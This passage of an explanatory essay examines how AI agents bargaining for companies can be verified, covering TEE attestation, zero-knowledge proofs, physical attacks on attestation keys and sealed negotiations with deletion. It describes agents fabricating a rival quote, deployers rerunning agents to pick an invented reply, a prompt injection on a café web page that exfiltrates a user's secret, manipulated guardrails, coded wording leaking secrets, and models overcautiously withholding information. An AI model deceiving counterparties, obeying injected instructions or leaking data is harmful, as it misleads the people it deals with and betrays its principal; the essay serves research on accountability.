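3. The supplier sends a random number, so that the deployer can't reuse an old report.
4. The software creates a new signing key. The processor produces a report containing the measurement, the random number and the public half of the new key, and signs it with a key that the manufacturer has certified.
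5. The supplier checks the manufacturer's certificate, the random number and whether the processor has current security updates. It also compares the measurement with the auditor's hash.
6. During the talks, the supplier accepts only messages signed with the new key.

The new key ties the report to the negotiation. Without it, the deployer could attest one agent and use another to negotiate. The auditor's work also covers more deals than in an escrow audit, because one review of the software can apply to every deal until the software changes.

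The measurement covers only what the processor loads and measures. If the software adds the buyer's commitment to the report, the supplier can see that the agent loaded the mandate fixed on 1 October, without learning the $95. The language model is harder to cover because many agents send their prompts to a provider's servers, and a TEE at the deployer can't show which model answered. To show that, the provider would have to attest its own servers, including the graphics processors that run the model.

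Attestation also depends on secrets stored in the hardware staying secret. In autumn 2025, researchers published three attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail. In each, someone with physical access to a server places a device between its processor and memory, using equipment that cost from about $50 to $1,000. WireTap and TEE.fail recovered keys that processors use to sign attestation reports, which would let an attacker present an ordinary program as a protected one. TEE.fail worked on recent Intel and AMD servers, and the researchers showed that it could also undermine attestation for Nvidia's AI chips.

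Intel and AMD replied that they do not design these products to resist physical attacks of this kind. By contrast, AMD issued updates to fix StackWarp, a software attack that researchers disclosed in January 2026. StackWarp lets someone who controls the host computer interfere with AMD's protected virtual machines.

The danger to the supplier depends on who has access to the machine. A deployer that owns the server has the opportunity and a motive to steal its key. The false $78 quote was worth $80,000 to the buyer, and a stolen key could work in later deals until the manufacturer revoked it. If the server belongs to a large cloud company, the deployer would probably need help from someone inside that company. A standard attestation report doesn't show where the machine is, so the supplier has to ask.

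### Proving a calculation without trusted hardware

A zero-knowledge proof shows that the prover knows a secret w for which a published check C(x, w) succeeds, where x is a public fact. It doesn't require the supplier to trust a processor. *zk-agreements* (Liu and Green, 2025) gives the usual requirements: a prover can convince the checker of a true statement, a false statement almost never passes, and the proof reveals nothing except that the statement is true.

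Suppose the buyer has signed its commitment and the agent now offers $88. The public facts are the offer and the commitment. The secrets are the mandate and the random value r. The check is

H(r, mandate) = commitment, and 88 ≤ the limit in the mandate.

The supplier learns that the buyer authorised at least $88, which it would have guessed from the offer anyway. The agent must not prove its authority for prices it has not offered, because the supplier could then find the buyer's limit by asking five questions, as it could with an auditor.

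The same method can prove that a particular model wrote a message. The message and commitments to the model's weights and prompt are public, but the provider doesn't have to reveal the weights. The check repeats the model's whole calculation, so the prover has to account for billions of steps. Published proof times give an idea of how long this takes, though the researchers used different hardware.

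| What the proof covers | Time to produce it |
|---|---|
| An offer is within a hidden price range (Roy and Singh, 2026) | 0.08 seconds |
| One run of GPT-2, a small model from 2019 (zkGPT, 2025) | Under 25 seconds |
| One run of a model with 13 billion parameters (zkLLM, 2024) | Under 15 minutes |

At 15 minutes per message, proofs for ten messages would take two and a half hours. Proofs for the leading closed models would probably take longer, since those models are probably much larger than 13 billion parameters, although newer proof systems may be faster. The two sides could negotiate at normal speed and produce the proofs before signing. Proof systems usually replace the model's decimal arithmetic with whole-number arithmetic, so they prove a run of a slightly altered model.

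### A genuine model can still lie

Even if the supplier has perfect proof that a certain model, with a certain prompt, wrote "a rival has quoted $78", the model might have made the quote up. In the earlier example, an expert reran the agent 40 times, and it invented a rival quote in 12 of those runs. The proof would be valid for those 12 runs too, because it shows where the sentence came from, not whether it is true.

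The deployer could also exploit this randomness. If the agent invents a quote in 30% of runs, a deployer that runs it ten times has a 97% chance (1 − 0.7¹⁰) of getting at least one reply with an invented quote. It can send that reply with a genuine attestation and discard the rest. To prevent this, the attested software should number its messages and refuse to answer the same message twice. It also needs a record of past messages that the deployer can't reset.

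Even if the buyer's agent is attested, the buyer could run a second agent under another company's name to find out how low the supplier will go, then pass the answer to the first. Two managers could also agree on a price by phone and have their agents act out a negotiation for the record. Roy and Singh acknowledge that their system can't prevent this kind of collusion.

Attestation also doesn't prove that the agent's inputs are true. If somebody puts a forged email from the rival in the agent's inbox, an honest agent will repeat the false price, and the attestation will correctly show that the agent read the email.

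For the $78 quote, a proof about the email would therefore be more useful than a proof about the model. Many mail servers sign outgoing messages with a key that belongs to the sender's domain. The buyer could use a zero-knowledge proof to show that it holds a signed email from the rival's domain offering this part for $78, without revealing the rest of the email or the buyer's limit. The supplier would still not know whether the rival had later withdrawn the offer by phone, or had written it as a favour to the buyer.

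### Attesting a short rule instead of a model

Attestation is most useful when the program is short enough to understand. Suppose all the agent's messages pass through a small program, which I'll call the gate, that enforces two rules:

- Block any commitment above the limit in the buyer's mandate.
- Allow a rival's price only in a separate field, and only if the rival's signed offer is for the same part and quantity and has not expired.

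An auditor can read the gate's code and work out what it will do in every case, so a supplier that knows the gate ran knows a good deal about how the agent can behave. The supplier can't learn this from the hash of a language model, because nobody can read the model's weights and work out what the model will do in every case.

The gate also keeps the buyer's policy private. The supplier only has to reject messages that the gate has not signed, so it doesn't need to know which model the buyer uses, what the system prompt contains or how the agent makes concessions. AP2 similarly leaves its checks to ordinary code, and Liu's benchmark used a program to stop agents from exceeding their limits.

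The rules can only cover things that ordinary code can recognise. The gate can compare two prices, but it can't reliably determine whether "we have cheaper options" refers to a real offer. An agent behind the gate could still invent a deadline or exaggerate its difficulties, so the supplier should treat any claim outside the separate field as unverified.

A model can assess free text better than ordinary code can, so some developers use one as a guardrail, a filter that checks each message before it is sent. A 2026 proposal called proof-of-guardrail runs an agent and a published guardrail together in a TEE. The user can verify that the guardrail ran, while the developer's agent stays private. The researchers built this for OpenClaw, an open-source agent, and measured the added delay and cost. They warn that a dishonest developer could manipulate the guardrail into approving bad messages.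 A supplier would face the same risk from a deployer, which can test the guardrail in private for as long as it likes.

### What researchers have built so far

Roy and Singh's system comes closest to the machine-part example because it combines several of these tools in agents that bargain over prices. Each agent runs in a TEE and sends a report containing its code's hash, which the other side checks against a public registry. Each offer comes with a proof that it is within the agent's hidden price range. Attestation takes 45 milliseconds per session.

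In tests based on public data about insurance costs and 10,324 shipments of goods, about 87% of negotiations ended in an acceptable deal. The tests measured speed, energy use and the quality of deals, but none included a dishonest party trying to run altered code or fake a proof. The paper gives ARM TrustZone and Intel SGX as examples of a suitable trusted execution environment (TEE), but it describes the test devices only by their processor cores, memory and AI chips. The results are therefore evidence that the checks might be fast enough for live bargaining, but much weaker evidence that they would survive an attack.

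Attestation is harder to rely on when the agent runs on the buyer's own device, because the party the supplier is trying to check then holds the hardware. Running the agent there does keep the $95 from a provider that may also serve the supplier. The 2025 attacks targeted servers, so they may not work on a phone or laptop, but Intel has dropped SGX from its newer consumer processors.

The system also sends difficult cases to a cloud model when its small local model is unsure. The code's hash doesn't cover the cloud model, so the supplier wouldn't know what had advised the agent in those cases.

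Before bargaining starts, the two agents run an encrypted check that reveals only whether their price ranges overlap. This avoids pointless talks, but a supplier could lie about its minimum. If it enters a false minimum of $94 and the answer is yes, it knows the buyer will pay at least $94. The agents should allow only one check per order, and even one could reveal too much if the supplier makes the final offer.

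Roy and Singh report that their system exposed about 14 bits of information in a medium-complexity negotiation, compared with 256 for a system that runs entirely in the cloud. Five bits are enough to identify one limit out of 31, so whether the $95 stays secret depends on what the exposed bits reveal. They also say that their figure leaves out what a counterparty can infer from response times and shrinking concessions.

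The system's guardrail is a neural network that predicts the outcome of a proposed move. It rejected 9% of moves, and reviewers agreed that 87% of the rejected moves would have led to poor results. An attestation would show that this guardrail ran, but the supplier would have no reason to care, because the guardrail protects the agent's own user. In a separate study of 45 people, average trust in the agent rose from 3.2 to 4.1 out of 5 when they could see a record of its decisions. These ratings measure how people felt about the agent rather than how well it negotiated, and even a tamper-proof record can describe a badly handled negotiation.

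Liu and Green's protocol lets two sides carry out a contract after the bargaining without publishing its terms. Both sides sign the contract and record a commitment to it on a blockchain. An evaluator later collects data about what happened, and a program in a TEE calculates how fully the seller performed. A smart contract, a program on the blockchain that holds the buyer's money, then divides the money in that proportion. The paper's example is a rental deposit, but for an order of 10,000 machine parts at $80 each, a result of 95% would give the supplier $760,000 and return $40,000 to the buyer.

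The zero-knowledge proof in this protocol shows that the contract is one of those recorded on the blockchain. The steps Liu and Green list for the proof don't recalculate the 95%. They assume nobody physically tampers with the TEE, which calculates that figure from the evaluator's data. If the evaluator miscounts the faulty parts, the proof will still pass and the smart contract will pay out the wrong amount.

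## What can each principal see when the agents negotiate in a sealed environment?

If both agents run inside the same trusted execution environment (TEE), they can share secrets that their principals would never exchange directly, because the software can delete the whole conversation if they don't reach an agreement. Deletion keeps each principal's secrets from the other, but it also destroys the evidence of how each agent behaved.

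### Selling an idea without giving it away

Suppose the machine-part supplier has invented a hardening process worth $100,000 to the buyer. The buyer won't pay until it knows what the process is, and once it knows, it can use the process without paying. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, called this a "fundamental paradox in the determination of demand for information". The paradox would disappear if the seller could keep full property rights in the information, but Arrow thought the law could only partly protect something so intangible. A buyer that can't inspect the process may pay what such ideas are worth on average, which is too little for a good one.

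Stephenson, Miller and colleagues (2025), in *NDAI*, propose letting AI agents look on the buyer's behalf. (The name is a play on NDA, a non-disclosure agreement.) Their procedure has four steps:

1. The supplier gives its agent the idea, and the buyer gives its agent a budget.
2. Inside the TEE, the supplier's agent shows the idea to the buyer's agent, and they bargain over the price.
3. If both accept, the software releases the idea to the buyer and the payment to the supplier together.
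4. If either refuses, or an agreed time runs out, the software deletes the session.

A zero-knowledge proof could show that the process has a property without revealing how it works, but the buyer would have to know which properties to ask about. Stephenson and colleagues imagine a buyer who gets proof that a product can lift 10,000 pounds on very little petrol, expects a forklift, and receives an elephant. The proof can also reveal too much, because a rival that learns a problem has a solution knows it is worth looking for one.

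### How the agents arrive at a price

Let v be the value of the idea if the two sides make a deal, and a the fraction of it that the seller could earn alone. Without a deal, the seller gets av and the buyer gets nothing. Stephenson and colleagues assume that the agents reach the Nash bargaining solution, which maximises the product of the two sides' gains from the deal. These gains add up to v − av, or (1 − a)v. The product of two numbers with a fixed sum is largest when they are equal, so each side gains (1 − a)v/2. The seller therefore receives

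av + (1 − a)v/2 = (1 + a)v/2,

which is a share of (1 + a)/2. If the supplier could earn 40% of the $100,000 alone, a is 0.4 and the price is $70,000. Each side is then $30,000 better off than without a deal.

The TEE doesn't enforce this split. The buyer could give its agent a budget of only $50,000, and the supplier might accept because that is still more than $40,000. This is Schelling's tactic of binding an agent to a limit. Stephenson and colleagues suggest that the supplier could respond by revealing only part of the idea, or that both sides could inspect the budget beforehand.

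The paper also covers agents that make mistakes. Suppose ideas are worth anything up to $100,000, the seller's share is 60%, and the buyer's agent misses the right price by a random amount in either direction. With a budget of $60,000, the buyer still expects to gain as long as the errors stay below $60,000. Without a budget, the buyer expects to lose once the errors can exceed $40,000. The seller's agent rejects any offer below the seller's full share, so half the negotiations fail. Both sides would have gained from a deal in each failed negotiation, and the software deletes the evidence that the buyer's agent made a mistake.

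### What the price reveals

The agreed price can reveal a secret even if the software releases nothing else. A buyer that pays $70,000 for a process worth $100,000 can use the formula to work out that the supplier would have earned only $40,000 alone. Similarly, if the agents settle halfway on the machine part, at $82.50, the buyer can work out the supplier's $70 cost from its own $12.50 gain and use that information when it orders again.

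A failed negotiation reveals less. If both agents followed the rule correctly, each principal learns only that no price suited both sides.

### How valuable a secret can be

Because attackers sometimes break into TEEs, Stephenson and colleagues would divide the encrypted secret among TEEs at several companies. Any k of these hosts could reconstruct it together, but fewer could not. The secret is safe if k hosts would lose more by conspiring than they would gain.

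Suppose each conspirator has an independent chance p of getting caught, and each pays a penalty C if anyone is caught. All k escape with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one gets caught is

q = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If they escape, each receives v/k. The conspiracy doesn't pay if

(1 − q)v/k ≤ qC, or v ≤ kC × q/(1 − q).

With three hosts and a 50% chance of catching each, all three escape one time in eight, so q is 7/8. The limit is then 3 × 7 × C, or 21 times the penalty.

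The inequality in the main text of *NDAI* appears to contain a mistake. It uses pᵏ, the chance of catching every conspirator, which would give a limit of only about 0.43C. The threshold printed beside it and the condition in the appendix both match the derivation above.

A 50% chance of detection is optimistic. Stephenson and colleagues use 0.5% per host in their own rough estimate, but assume that a group is easier to catch than the same number of separate offenders. Under that assumption, three conspirators face a 4.4% chance of detection, and the limit is 0.138C. If the penalty C is $7.5 billion, based on the revenue each host could lose, the limit is about $1 billion. If a group were no easier to catch, the limit would be about $340 million. The supplier's $100,000 process is far below either limit.

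These limits assume that the possible thieves are large companies with a business to lose. Neither an employee who steals a key nor a buyer that hosts the TEE on its own server risks $7.5 billion. If the same break-in would expose hundreds of secrets, the limit applies to their combined value. A seller whose idea is worth more than the limit can still earn more by revealing part of it than by revealing nothing.

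### Forgetting as a bargaining tactic

*Conditional Recall* (Schlegel and Sun, 2025) studies commitments to forget more generally. It starts with a game in which players remember everything they have seen and done, then offers one player an imaginary pill that erases chosen memories. After taking the pill, the player can no longer distinguish some situations that it could before. It remembers taking the pill, and the other players see it do so. A TEE could serve the same purpose for an AI agent.

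In their version of Arrow's problem, the buyer pays before inspecting the information and gets its money back only if it then forgets what it saw. Forgetting can also benefit the side that forgets. Suppose a customer visits a shop on two days and would pay the same amount each day, equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. A shop that remembers the first visit charges $30, then $60 the next day if the customer bought and $30 if not. Customers who expect this buy on the first day only if they would pay at least $60. The shop's average revenue is

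0.4 × ($30 + $60) + 0.3 × $30 = $45.

(The paper swaps the weights 0.4 and 0.3 in this sum, but its total is correct.) A shop that is known to forget charges $50 on both days and earns $50 on average. Customers no longer have a reason to hide what they would pay, but their average gain falls from $32.50 to $25.

In another example, a buyer offers $4,000 for a rug priced at $10,000, then takes the pill so it can't remember how long the haggling has lasted. In one equilibrium, the seller gives in because waiting no longer wears the buyer down.

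Schlegel and Sun apply their idea to many kinds of games, but mostly through examples. They offer no equivalent of the *NDAI* price formula or its limit on a secret's value, and they assume that the pill always works. Their rug-buyer example also shows that a counterparty can lose when an agent forgets, so the counterparty may have reason to object to deletion.

### Will an agent share a secret when it is safe?

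An agent that has the idea may still refuse to explain it. Bottazzi and Park (2026), in *Security awareness in LLM agents*, tested ten language models as sellers' agents. They asked each model for the full technical details of ten inventions under four conditions, with five repetitions, for 2,000 runs in total. Another model scored each reply from 0 (revealing nothing) to 1 (revealing everything). The table shows the average for all ten models and for two that reacted very differently.

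| What the agent was told | All ten models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is not in a TEE | 0.303 | 0.184 | 0.629 |
| It is in a TEE, with no way to check | 0.445 | 0.237 | 0.750 |
| It is in a TEE, and the attestation is valid | 0.468 | 0.640 | 0.219 |
| It is in a TEE, but the attestation fails | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.009 |

Compared with the unsupported claim, a valid attestation made seven models reveal more and three reveal less. The overall average rose only slightly, from 0.445 to 0.468, because large changes in opposite directions partly offset each other. A failed attestation made all ten models reveal less.

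At least half of GPT-4o's replies after a valid attestation scored zero. The model may have become suspicious, or having to call the checking tool may have disrupted its replies. The scores can't distinguish between these explanations.

No agent ran in a real TEE, and the tool returned a scripted result. Each run measured only one reply, so the experiment doesn't show whether the agents would have reached a deal. Newer models may behave differently.

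Ordinary software could make the security decision instead, by checking the attestation and giving the agent the invention only if the attestation is valid. This would prevent a gullible agent from revealing the invention in an unsafe environment, but it wouldn't make a cautious agent more willing to disclose it. Claude Opus 4.6 scored only 0.250 even with a valid attestation. In an earlier test with the board game Diplomacy, Bottazzi and Park found that language models formed fewer and weaker alliances when they believed they could negotiate in a sealed environment.

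Repeating the main experiment in a real sealed environment would be difficult, because nobody outside could read the replies to score them.

### What a failed negotiation hides from the principal

A principal has the same difficulty as the researchers. Suppose the supplier would accept $60,000 for its process, and the sealed negotiation ends without a deal. The supplier's agent may have refused a $65,000 offer by mistake, been too cautious to explain the process, or followed a hidden instruction in the other agent's message that told it to leave. Or the process may have been worth less than the supplier thought. The supplier sees "no deal" in every case and doesn't know whether to change its instructions, its agent or its price.

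A common failure is for an agent to reveal the whole process and then walk away. Deletion makes this less serious, because the buyer is left with nothing it can use, provided every copy is deleted. Missed deals are therefore a bigger concern than leaked secrets in a sealed negotiation.

A successful negotiation can be hard to check too, because each principal receives only the final agreement. If the buyer's agent lowered the price by falsely claiming that a cheaper rival process existed, the supplier has no message to show an auditor or a court. A human agent would normally have to report such a claim, as well as a refused $65,000 offer. Principals can waive those reports by agreeing to deletion, but they have to agree before they know what the reports would have contained.

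*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that authorised parties be able, during and after an agent's work, to reconstruct its decisions, including the plans it rejected. Complete deletion makes later reconstruction impossible.

Deletion may also be incomplete. If an agent sends its prompts to a model outside the TEE, the model's provider may keep a copy. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that Anthropic requires 30 days' retention for businesses that use Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Under that policy, an agent built on either model couldn't promise immediate deletion. The provider would hold the principals' secrets, and neither principal could read the record.

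### What could survive deletion?

The principals could agree to keep some information after a failed negotiation. The table compares four ways to do this for the supplier's process.

| What survives | What the supplier could learn | What could leak |
|---|---|---|
| The full log, sealed for an auditor | Whatever the auditor may report, such as the refused $65,000 | The process itself, if someone steals the key or the auditor talks |
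| A log of the offers only | Which offers its agent refused | What the buyer's agent thought the process was worth |
| One of four fixed reasons | Roughly why the talks failed | Up to two bits per negotiation |
| The result of a check inside the TEE | The answer to a question agreed in advance | The answer, and anything hidden in its wording |

A sealed log is the best evidence in a dispute. *AUDITA* (2026) describes earlier research on computer networks in which every machine signs its messages into tamper-evident logs that others audit. Auditors can then trace a fault they detect to the machine responsible, and a machine's log can disprove a false accusation against it. If both agents signed their messages, the supplier could prove that the buyer's agent had made up a rival process. But the log would preserve the supplier's idea after the talks failed, and the supplier would have to trust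 the auditor as well as the TEE.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) gives one option for old records as deleting the log but keeping its hashes. That wouldn't help the supplier, because hashes alone can't show what happened.

A log of offers leaves out the technical details but can still show the buyer how much its agent thought the process was worth. If the buyer knows that a is 0.4 and sees that its agent offered $70,000, it can infer a valuation of $100,000. It may then look for the process on its own. Schlegel and Sun make a similar point about an oil company that asks to buy your house, since its interest suggests that there is oil underneath. The log should therefore go to the auditor and not to the buyer.

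The software would reveal less if it gave each principal a reason for failed talks from a fixed list, such as price, doubts about the idea, lack of authority or lack of time. Even then, a buyer who sees "price" can infer that the process probably works. Like an auditor's answers, these reports reveal more with each attempt to negotiate, so the parties should limit how often they try.

OpenAI is testing a comparable system for detecting misuse. Its customers receive full alerts, while OpenAI sees only the category and severity unless a customer shares more. This arrangement is harder to apply to a negotiation because neither principal is entitled to the full alert. OpenAI also says that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions. An agent that wrongly refuses one good offer may look unlucky, but its principal should worry if 20 of its negotiations have failed over price.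 Totals over many negotiations would show such a pattern while revealing little about any one counterparty.

### An investigator inside the TEE

A second program could read the whole conversation before it's deleted and report only its findings. Shiina, Takahashi and colleagues (2026), in *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI*, built a system that could support this. It keeps a user's data inside a TEE unless the software first records exactly what will leave, who will receive it and why. The user can read this record later.

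In the demonstration, a user told an agent a secret and later asked for a café's opening hours. An instruction hidden on the café's web page made the agent send the secret to an outside address, but the agent's answer mentioned only the opening hours. The user could see in the record what the agent had sent. An investigating agent inside the TEE then read the stored messages and reported the cause to the provider without repeating the secret. Recording each disclosure added only 0.44% to the average time of 723 simulated tasks.

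The system doesn't yet cover negotiations, because Shiina and colleagues leave out data that combines information from several users. Most messages between the two agents would combine such information, since an offer depends on both the seller's idea and the buyer's budget. If both principals had a right to read everything that left the sealed environment, each could read the report meant for the other.

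The researchers also assume that the provider won't hide information in coded form. If an investigator could word the same finding in 32 ways, its choice of wording could reveal which of 31 possible limits the buyer has. A yes-or-no answer leaves much less room for this, but it can still reveal something about the buyer. If the supplier asked whether its agent had refused an offer of at least $60,000, it would learn from a "yes" that its agent needs fixing, but also that the buyer's agent had been willing to pay that much.

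The software could avoid the missed deal by automatically accepting any such offer before deleting the session. But a buyer that knew this rule would have less reason to raise its offer, because its last offer might succeed even if the supplier's agent had refused it.

An investigator can make mistakes too. Tetali's *Improving Safety with Privacy* lists appeals among the challenges for systems that check private data this way. Once the session is gone, nobody can review the investigator's answer. Keeping the session for another 14 days would allow an appeal, but it would also give a thief 14 more days to steal the process.

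The supplier can find some of its agent's faults before the real talks by testing it in the same software against an invented buyer. It could have that buyer offer $65,000 and see whether its agent refuses. Because the supplier controls both sides of the test, it can keep the full transcript without exposing anyone else's secrets.
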